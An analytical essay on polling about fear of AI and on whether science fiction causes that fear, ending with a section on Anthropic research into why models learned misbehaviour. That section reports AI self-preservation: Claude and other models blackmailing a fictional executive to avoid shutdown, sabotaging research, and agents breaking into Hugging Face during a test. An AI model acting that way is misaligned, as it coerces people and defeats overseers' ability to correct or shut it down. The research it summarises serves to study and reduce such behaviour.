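In April 2023, YouGov tested how much the design of its poll affected the answers. It had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier questions in that poll had raised the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made respondents more pessimistic. YouGov then polled another 1,000 people without those earlier questions. It let them answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. Again, 46% were concerned, so leading questions don't explain the concern.

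The second poll also shows that people readily call themselves concerned. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes in the poll. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion. Concern also differed from expectation, since 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about it.

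Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Logically, the figure for AI should be no higher, since AI is only one way for humanity to end. YouGov explains the difference as a form of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to picture. Films could supply that picture for AI and for aliens, but the poll doesn't test this.

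Some people also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% of respondents must therefore have called both likely. A machine can escape control without being cleverer than people, but many of these respondents probably meant only that either outcome seemed possible.

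People who expect AI to wipe out humanity may still not treat it as an urgent issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but 25% of voters thought so and didn't name AI among their two most important issues. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, barely more than the 6% of all voters who did. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see it in their own lives.

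### How concern has changed since 2023

YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in a November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov's own figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, when the margin of error was about four points. Concern fell and then mostly recovered over those two years, while the technology improved steadily.

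The latest polling shows a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have discouraged some of his supporters from sharing these concerns. The cause of the split must have affected liberals more than conservatives since 2023, so *The Terminator*, released in 1984, is unlikely to explain it.

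The split may be specific to extinction, or it may be recent. The website Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI, using data from October 2025, according to Travis M.'s longer report on the same study. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern. A statistical model that included demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were.

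In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, even though the older group has had several more decades to watch films about rebellious computers. But young people were also about twice as likely to be concerned about extinction from any cause, so much of the gap has little to do with AI.

British polls are a better test of whether familiar stories are enough to create this fear. In 2016, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5% chose robots or AI, even though HAL, Skynet and Ava had all appeared on screen by then. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share stayed low for years and then jumped in 2023. ChatGPT had recently come out, and leading researchers had publicly warned that AI could cause extinction. The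 stories may have made those warnings easier to imagine, but few people had put AI among the most likely causes before ChatGPT and the warnings.

### The news before the autumn polls

The polls of autumn 2026 followed months of alarming news. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, an incident Rojas compares with HAL. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the danger to humanity, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development.

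Public First polled people while those warnings were in the headlines, as Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) points out. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the reports that major AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*.

This makes it hard to attribute the autumn results to films. Someone who worried about autonomous agents in September may have been thinking of Skynet, but may just as well have read about the Hugging Face incident. It resembles an AI rebellion story in outline, because machines escape and attack, but the motive METR describes is much closer to a misspecified goal than to a wish for power. People had also heard executives call their own technology dangerous. About half of the Americans in Public First's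 poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

Three repeated questions give some idea of how much the news changed people's general view of AI:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 42% expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative in February and March 2026, and 39% in June and July, before most of the summer's news. Most of the respondents were the same people, and the change is small enough to be chance.
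- Quinnipiac found in March that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%.
- Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August. The poll's margin of error was three points.

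General pessimism about AI was therefore already high before the summer, and the news did little to increase it. The news might have had more effect on views about human survival or machines that act on their own, but none of these questions covers those topics.

People outside the United States share this worry. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In every country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Among Americans, 17% called this outcome almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

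### *Scary Robots* and the British public

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave and colleagues asked the public about the four hopes and four fears from Cave and Dihal's survey of fiction. The market research agency GfK ran the study online for the BBC and weighted the answers of 1,078 respondents to represent the United Kingdom. People who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure whether they had, answered no further questions about it. The others described AI in their own words, read a short definition, and then saw eight statements in random order, not labelled as good or bad.

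For each statement, respondents said whether they had heard the idea before, and rated on ten-point scales how concerned or excited they felt and how likely they thought it was. Cave and colleagues counted only the top three and bottom three ratings on each scale, so these figures leave out anyone who answered near the middle.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
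|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
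| Transform medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The statement about powerful computers is supposed to represent an uprising, but it doesn't describe one. Computers could become more powerful than people and still obey them, and the statement doesn't mention the computers' goals. The 45% who were concerned may have been imagining a revolt, or only a world in which people no longer understand the machines that run things. Few of them can have thought it was close, since only 20% to 23% of each age group expected it to affect them in their lifetime.

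The statement about weapons represents the hope of gaining power through AI, which Cave and Dihal had found in fiction, but twice as many people were concerned as excited. The concerned respondents were apparently uneasy about the weapons themselves or about what people would do with them.

Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots and about 8% volunteered some anxiety, including one who feared "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title is the term they had to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider these numbers too small to support any conclusion. People can also absorb an idea from a film without naming it years later.

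Many respondents felt powerless. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some blamed companies or politicians. One thought governments were too weak to control "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". Feeling powerless may also help explain why the American voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction didn't make it a priority, since people may see little point in focusing on something they can't affect.

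The results are partly out of date. The study came out three years before ChatGPT, and 11% of respondents said they had never heard of AI. Cave and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the study: the statement about replacing people covered relationships as well as jobs, so it overlapped with the one about preferring AI to human company.

In a later poll of 1,287 British adults, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. This isn't directly comparable with the 45% in *Scary Robots*, because it concerns a more drastic outcome and because 45 of the 75 points come from people who were only somewhat concerned. Economic fears are about as widespread. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten of the British public worry about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs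 than it creates. One in five expects it to cause civil unrest, as the robots do in *R.U.R.*

### Which fictional fears the answers match

The polls match the fear of losing control quite well. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But people can lose control without a revolt. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, a loss closer to what happens to the helpless population of *The Machine Stops* than to Skynet's victims. The most common fear in that poll, at 73%, was of AI hacking secure computer systems. Of the seven stories, *Silicon Valley* comes closest to this, when PiperNet learns to break encryption.

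The polls also show distrust of the people who make AI, who are reckless in some of these stories. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. People with these views would find Nathan Bateman and the leaders who armed Colossus believable, but they may have formed their views by reading about real companies.

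Distrust of powerful people extends well beyond the technology industry. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year what they fear, and AI has entered the ten most common fears for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that corrupt government officials remained the top fear, followed by another world war and then AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy came seventh. Chapman collected these answers in the spring, before the Hugging Face incident.

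The evidence for a fear of machines that want to rule is much weaker, mainly because these pollsters didn't ask about it. The 33% who told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about autonomous agents could have had Skynet in mind, or a program like Son of Anton that follows an order too literally. To separate these fears, a pollster would have to ask whether people expect AI to seek power for itself or to do harm while carrying out its instructions. The share who fear machines that want to rule could also be higher than 33%, since some people who chose human misuse may fear both.

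Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the opinions of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on 71 scenarios. One scenario was "AI considers humans as a threat", which is almost exactly how Reese explains Skynet's attack. This comes a little closer to describing a motive to dominate, but a machine that sees people as a threat might only want to protect itself. Across all the scenarios, the public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did.

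The mistreatment of machines is central to *R.U.R.* and *Ex Machina*, but it seems to worry the public very little. Of the 16 concerns in Clearer Thinking's study, the suffering of AI systems ranked last by a clear margin, probably because many people find it implausible that AI could be conscious. Someone who doubts that a machine can suffer is unlikely to expect a revolt driven by pride and resentment, like the one Radius leads in *R.U.R.*, but could still fear a machine that seeks power without feeling anything.

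One respondent to the AP-NORC poll, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and thought people related to it. But his own greatest concern was losing his job, and he could picture a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

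## Whether the stories cause the fear

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, may worry about AI because he saw the film, or he may worry for other reasons and have used the film to describe his fear. Many specialists assume that films cause such fears. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, experts complain that popular culture polarises opinion about AI and distracts people from what the technology can currently do. Their impressions of the public are weak evidence of how audiences react.

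*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on fictional AI and robots, describes a more sceptical view from Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers. She argued in 2010 that blaming science fiction for people's fears gives scientists an excuse not to answer them.

### How a story could change what people fear

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring portrayals in the media changes what audiences believe about the world. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to study television as a whole. One crime drama is unlikely to change anyone's view of crime, but a viewer who sees murders on screen every evening for years may come to overestimate how common murder is. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, because someone who mostly watches science fiction sees different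 things from someone who mostly watches sport.

If the theory is right, people who watch the most science fiction should hold beliefs closest to the genre's usual message. That predicts fear of AI only if the usual message is frightening, and it may not be. Most of the servant robots in the film survey from Tehran were loyal, so people who watch many of those films might come to trust robots.

Narrative transportation is mental and emotional absorption in a story. Absorbed viewers are less inclined to argue with what they are watching. The theory therefore predicts that even one film can change a belief, with the greatest effect on the most absorbed viewers. The two processes can also work together, since somebody who enjoyed being absorbed in one film about robots will probably look for another.

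### What surveys of viewers have found

The clearest survey evidence linking science fiction with fear comes from Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, whose study Pintér summarises. In 2015 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans to rate on a seven-point scale how often they watched science fiction on television and in films. People who watched more were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences. The relationship was moderate. About 26% of the sample reported medium or high fear.

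*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found no overall relationship of this kind, but it measured support for AI instead of fear. The survey organisation NORC interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Respondents said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. Their answers gave each person a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). The average in March was 2.53.

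How often people watched science fiction was not significantly related to their support in March or to how that support changed by autumn. By a rough calculation from the published figures, near-daily viewers could plausibly have lost about 0.1 points of support over the six months or gained about 0.25, compared with people who seldom watched. A large average effect in either direction is therefore unlikely. Total television viewing made no significant difference either, which is evidence against the original form of cultivation theory.

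Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Thirteen percent mentioned some danger, 11% science fiction and 9% progress. Fifty-six people, about 3% of the sample, spoke of AI taking over or ending the world, and 35 named the Terminator or Skynet. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention science fiction, but no more likely to mention danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention danger, and also progress. Many answers were only a word or two long, so they may leave out some of the fears people had.

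Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicts for autumn 2020 among people at the extremes of each habit.

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
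| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science-fiction fans who followed technology news were more favourable to AI than other people, while fans who often talked about technology were less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news and conversation led fans to interpret the films differently. Of 114 news stories about AI from the period, 55% presented it as a source of progress and 33% as a source of danger. People who followed such news may have concluded that the menacing machines in films were exaggerated. In conversation, frightening machines may come up more often than helpful ones because they are more dramatic.

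This explanation is a guess, since the survey didn't record what respondents read or said. The combinations also explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's support. If the explanation is right, the pattern may have changed since 2020. News about AI was alarming for much of 2026, and a fan who followed it closely might now find the films more believable.

In some surveys, people who watch more science fiction are more enthusiastic about the technology they are asked about. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people could live on it). Frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of both, and the link was about twice as strong for mind uploading. People who felt more absorbed in science fiction also considered both technologies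 more likely.

Fiction often shows mind uploading going wrong. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", for example, a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. But a frightening story can also make a technology seem possible and exciting, as the horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) did for virtual reality.

People can also fear a technology and support it at the same time. In *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues found in a national survey that attention to science fiction was associated with perceptions of both the risks and the benefits of human genome editing. If the same is true of AI, Liang and Lee's result needn't conflict with the one from 2020, because science fiction fans could be afraid of AI and still want it built.

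### Why a correlation can't settle the question

People choose what they watch, so their worry or enthusiasm may come before the viewing. A third factor, such as curiosity about the future, could also lead people both to watch the films and to think harder about the risks.

The repeated interviews in the 2020 survey help with this problem, because the researchers knew how much people watched before their opinions changed. But the interviews covered only six months. If someone had become afraid of AI after seeing *The Terminator* as a teenager, their first score would already reflect that fear, and the second interview would show no change.

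People who don't watch the films may also absorb their ideas. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another disliked science fiction but knew about AI takeovers from friends and internet jokes. If this is common, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the films' influence, because both groups have encountered many of the same ideas.

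Where evidence is missing, researchers sometimes offer a plausible explanation. In an Italian survey by Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca, which Pintér describes, people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. Sartori and Bocca attributed this partly to dark fiction such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. That may be right, but young Americans told YouGov they were more worried than older Americans about human extinction from any cause, so something other than fiction about AI may be responsible.

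*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a study of American opinion, is more cautious and leaves open whether media exposure causes people's views. Its participants' strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences, which the study describes as consistent with growing media attention to the dangers of AI. That concern is closer to a fear of a misspecified goal than to a fear of a machine that wants power.

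### Experiments with films, pictures and words

An experiment avoids self-selection if it randomly assigns who sees the film. Showing people films without a comparison group reveals very little. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science-fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Afterwards, nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic but, as Pintér notes, the study doesn't show what they thought beforehand.

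In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used a much better design. They randomly assigned 56 students (average age 21) to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about a man building a time machine and has nothing to do with robots. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly, using five-point scales, immediately after the film and again about two weeks later.

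Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots do than the control group, by a full point, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But the film didn't measurably change how willing they were to use one. On average they were 0.16 points more willing than the control group at first and 0.12 points later, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that science fiction can make people more accepting of robots, because they found an indirect effect. Their calculation has three steps:

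- Seeing the film raised the clarity of students' ideas by 1.00 points.
- Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that robots fitted the students' own principles.
- Each extra point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot.

Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points, which is statistically significant. But the study randomized only which film the students saw. The other two steps are correlations, so they have the same weakness as a survey. For example, students who already liked the idea of robots may have felt more confident that they understood them.

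The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of robots may also have put some students off, which would cancel out part of the gain. They also acknowledge that the study's small sample may have kept it from detecting the film's overall effect. The results are compatible with anything from a fall in willingness of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds of a point.

The experiment is also a weak test of transportation. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed didn't respond differently from the rest. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

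The experiment used a film about a friendly robot, so it can't show whether frightening films make people afraid, and the students answered no questions about fear of AI. Appel and colleagues accept that a story in which human arrogance produces a dangerous technology might have a more negative effect. The experiment does show that a single film can leave people with a clearer picture of a machine for at least two weeks.

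Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to attract attention. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter write on Good Authority that nobody had really tested whether popular culture influences the debate in this way. In 2013, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their study.

According to Pintér, neither the way the survey presented the weapons nor a reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on people's attitudes. But people who watched a lot of science fiction were much more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had thought about it just beforehand. Viewers of frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

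The researchers could control the wording and the reminder, but not what people had been watching for years. The most striking results are about those viewing habits, so self-selection could explain them. The reminder's apparent effect on heavy viewers is more interesting because it suggests that thinking about fiction can influence a person's answer, though the effect may last only a few minutes. People might also oppose a weapon without fearing that it will seize power, for example because they want a human being to be accountable for each death.

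Carpenter reports on the blog Duck of Minerva that support for a campaign against these weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". She concludes that people find the weapons themselves scary, whatever they are called, and that campaigners are channelling an existing concern. Her conclusion about the label is reasonable, but it leaves open where the concern came from, since people who grew up with *The Terminator* may think of killer robots without hearing the term.

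Pictures may influence people more when paired with an argument. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which participants saw images of AI alongside text that presented it as either progress or a danger. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw helpful robots with the text about progress. If films work the same way, those about Skynet may frighten people most when the news already seems to confirm the plot.

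Fiction can also change opinions that researchers didn't expect it to. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no evidence that they reduced trust in politics, although many had assumed they would. Experiments on AI stories should therefore measure more than fear of machines.

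### Futures that people can imagine but don't expect

The Budapest interviews suggest that science fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021–2022 and another 30 in 2024–2025, none of them studying science or technology. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately to say what they thought would happen. Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review, as background for these interviews, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

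The students found it easier to imagine bad futures than good ones. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without being prompted, and about a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario. When asked to describe a very negative future, one said, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Only a few students drew on hopeful fiction, and one of their examples was *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

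Most of the students either did not expect the bad futures to happen or thought they were one or two hundred years away. They typically thought films exaggerated a problem with some truth in it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six found it completely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so negative.

Vicsek and Pinter conclude that their findings challenge simple assumptions about "sci-fi-induced fear". They also raise the possibility that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, which complaints about Hollywood rarely consider. Someone who hears that an AI system has resisted being switched off may think of HAL or Skynet and assume the report is exaggerated.

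The interviews are weaker evidence that science fiction causes the imagination gap. They had no comparison group, so they can't show how easily these students would have imagined a bad future if they had never heard of *The Matrix*. Disasters may be easier to describe than happiness, and several students made a similar point when they said that films need conflict. The sample is also small, young and educated, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

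Experience with real AI seems to reduce people's reliance on films. Students in the later interviews, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar programs, talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. But some thought AI's rapid progress made science fiction look more realistic.

### Whether dystopian films make the public afraid

These studies don't establish that dystopian films make people afraid of AI, though the claim is plausible. Liang and Lee found that viewers were more fearful but couldn't show why. None of the experiments showed people a film about an AI takeover and measured their fear weeks later.

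The timing doesn't fit a simple version of the claim either. Pintér cites an analysis of *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 that found the association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, probably because of *Terminator 2*. Yet few Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction until 2023. Films might have created a fear that stayed dormant until ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it, but this would be hard to distinguish from a fear that the news alone created.

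There is also some evidence that people discount what they learn from unrealistic stories. Appel and colleagues describe research by David Rapp and others, who found that people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from ordinary ones. A viewer may therefore learn from a film about time-travelling cyborgs but trust it less than a realistic drama.

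A more limited claim has better support. Films give people vivid, widely understood examples of dangerous AI to use when they talk about the subject. These examples could make an existing worry easier to express, and perhaps stronger, without creating it. Pintér similarly concludes that science fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends strongly on context. That is probably true, but useful only if researchers can say which contexts matter, as the 2020 survey tried to do for news and conversation.

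### An experiment that would test the claim

A better test would randomly assign adults to one of three stories and measure their fears several weeks later. In one story, an AI would want to rule people. In another, it would do the same harm because its goal was misspecified. The control group would see an equally tense story without AI.

Existing films are a poor choice, because they differ in too many ways. *The Terminator* is far more violent than the last episode of *Silicon Valley*, so a difference in how their audiences respond might have nothing to do with the machine's motive. Researchers could instead make two versions of a short film in which a computer that runs a city's power grid locks out its operators, and people die. In one version the computer announces that it intends to rule the city, while in the other the operators discover that it is obeying an order to prevent power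 cuts whatever the consequences. In a control film, a flood would cause the same deaths.

Participants would answer questions about AI a few weeks before the film, immediately after it and six weeks later. The questions should be part of a longer survey on several subjects, so that few people guess the purpose. Unlike the polls, they should separate power-seeking AI from AI that does harm by following instructions, and ask both how likely and how worrying people find each. A question about pandemics would show whether the film had made people gloomier in general.

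The sample would have to be much larger than Appel's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 15.7/*d*² people in each group. With 28 people per group, they can reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is more than one film is likely to produce. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,200 across three groups. If 38% dropped out, as in the 2020 survey, they would have to recruit about 1,900.

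If the people who saw the domination film came to expect power-seeking AI more than either other group did, the film would have caused that particular fear. If both AI films increased both fears equally, the machine's motive would matter less than the harm it did. An alarming news event during the six weeks would distort the results less than it would in a survey, because all three groups would hear about it.

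If the groups still didn't differ after six weeks, one film probably has little lasting effect on adults who already know this kind of story. That result wouldn't rule out cultivation, which is supposed to take years. Researchers could test it more closely by showing people a different film every week for several months. They would learn most from people who don't already know such stories, though those people may be hard to find.

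## AI models that learn from stories about AI

Researchers can train a language model on text that contains almost no stories about rebellious machines, whereas they can't raise people without such stories. They can also add the stories and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude would blackmail people in a test. Anthropic's researchers suspected that Claude had learned this behaviour from science fiction.

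### How a story could affect a model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Much of the text comes from the internet, so it includes novels, film summaries and arguments about Skynet as well as news and science. A model will predict stories about AI better if it has learned that fictional computers usually resist when their crew decides to switch them off.

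In this way, the model learns how AI characters generally behave. This can affect its answers as well as its fiction, because it answers a question the same way it continues a story. If a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant about to be shut down, its reply may draw on texts in which an AI was in that position.

Developers then put the model through post-training, in which they give it examples of good answers and reward it for behaving as they want. This is partly for alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend and value. The new behaviour should override the old expectation in situations that resemble the examples, but in other situations the expectation may still determine what the model does.

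### The blackmail test

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 monitored email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Claude discovered that Kyle Johnson, an executive who was about to shut it down, was having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, and GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 80% of runs. The researchers had deliberately given the models a goal, a threat and the means to blackmail someone, and Anthropic says it has never seen Claude do this in real use.

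The models' stated reasons had little to do with power. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints typical reasoning from a model whose goal was to serve American interests. The reasoning favoured blackmail because "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". Self-preservation here served the model's task, which is one reason journalists' comparisons with HAL fit better than those with Skynet.

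### Three possible explanations

Kutasov and colleagues, who did the research for Anthropic, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
- Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
- Safety training had gaps, so Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model didn't use tools on its own. In the blackmail test, Claude had an inbox and could send messages without anyone's approval.

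Two changes to the training support this explanation. Better examples of ethical behaviour made the model behave better even in situations unlike the examples. Adding documents in the style of pretraining text, without changing the later training, did too. Kutasov and colleagues also gave several versions of a smaller model further training by reward. Misbehaviour kept falling, even in the version without the added documents, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But that training used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it is a poor test of whether training for other abilities caused the problem.

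They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude. They think the model then detaches from the safety-trained Claude character and treats the instructions as "the beginning of a dramatic story". This experiment was about sabotaging cancer research, although IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* describes it as a blackmail test.

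The name experiment is good evidence that the safety training was tied to one character, but weaker evidence about how fiction affected the model. If most of the safety examples featured an assistant called Claude, an unfamiliar name could make the training less effective even if the model had never learned from a story about AI.

### What invented stories changed

To change the model's expectations, Kutasov and colleagues had another model write stories about AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, then on ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, even though none of the stories was written to resemble the tests.

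In later experiments, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to a larger collection of documents about the constitution. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's inner life as it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism, to show the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Compared with the documents alone, adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A large mix of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

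In another method, which worked without stories, Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these chats reduced average misbehaviour on three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. Training on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI refused to misbehave in situations much like the tests reduced it only to 15%. The reasons given in an example seem to matter more than how closely it resembles the test.

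These results show that good stories can improve a model, but they can't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones. They write only that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories".

The blackmail could have come from other sources. Pretraining text describes many human blackmailers, and a capable model might also infer a reason to avoid being switched off without drawing on a story. A proper test of the science-fiction explanation would require pretraining the same model twice, once with AI rebellion stories and once without, and then giving both versions the same later training.

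### From "most likely" to a headline

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, attributes the blackmail to the pretrained model and to post-training that failed to discourage it. It doesn't name science fiction as the cause, but on X the company wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a stronger claim about the cause, but it covers more than science fiction, since internet text also includes news reports, forum arguments and research papers about dangerous AI.

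Journalists mostly narrowed Anthropic's explanation for Claude's blackmail attempts to fiction. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes the X post but gives the cause as fictional stories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also narrows it to fiction, though its opening paragraphs include the words "most likely". The headlines correctly attribute the claim to Anthropic, but anyone who reads only them will think the company has found the cause.

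The article in The Next Web says Claude "did what the stories said it would do", but later concedes that this explanation may be incomplete. It also says the AI characters in Anthropic's new stories faced the same kind of threat as in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues specifically deny this.

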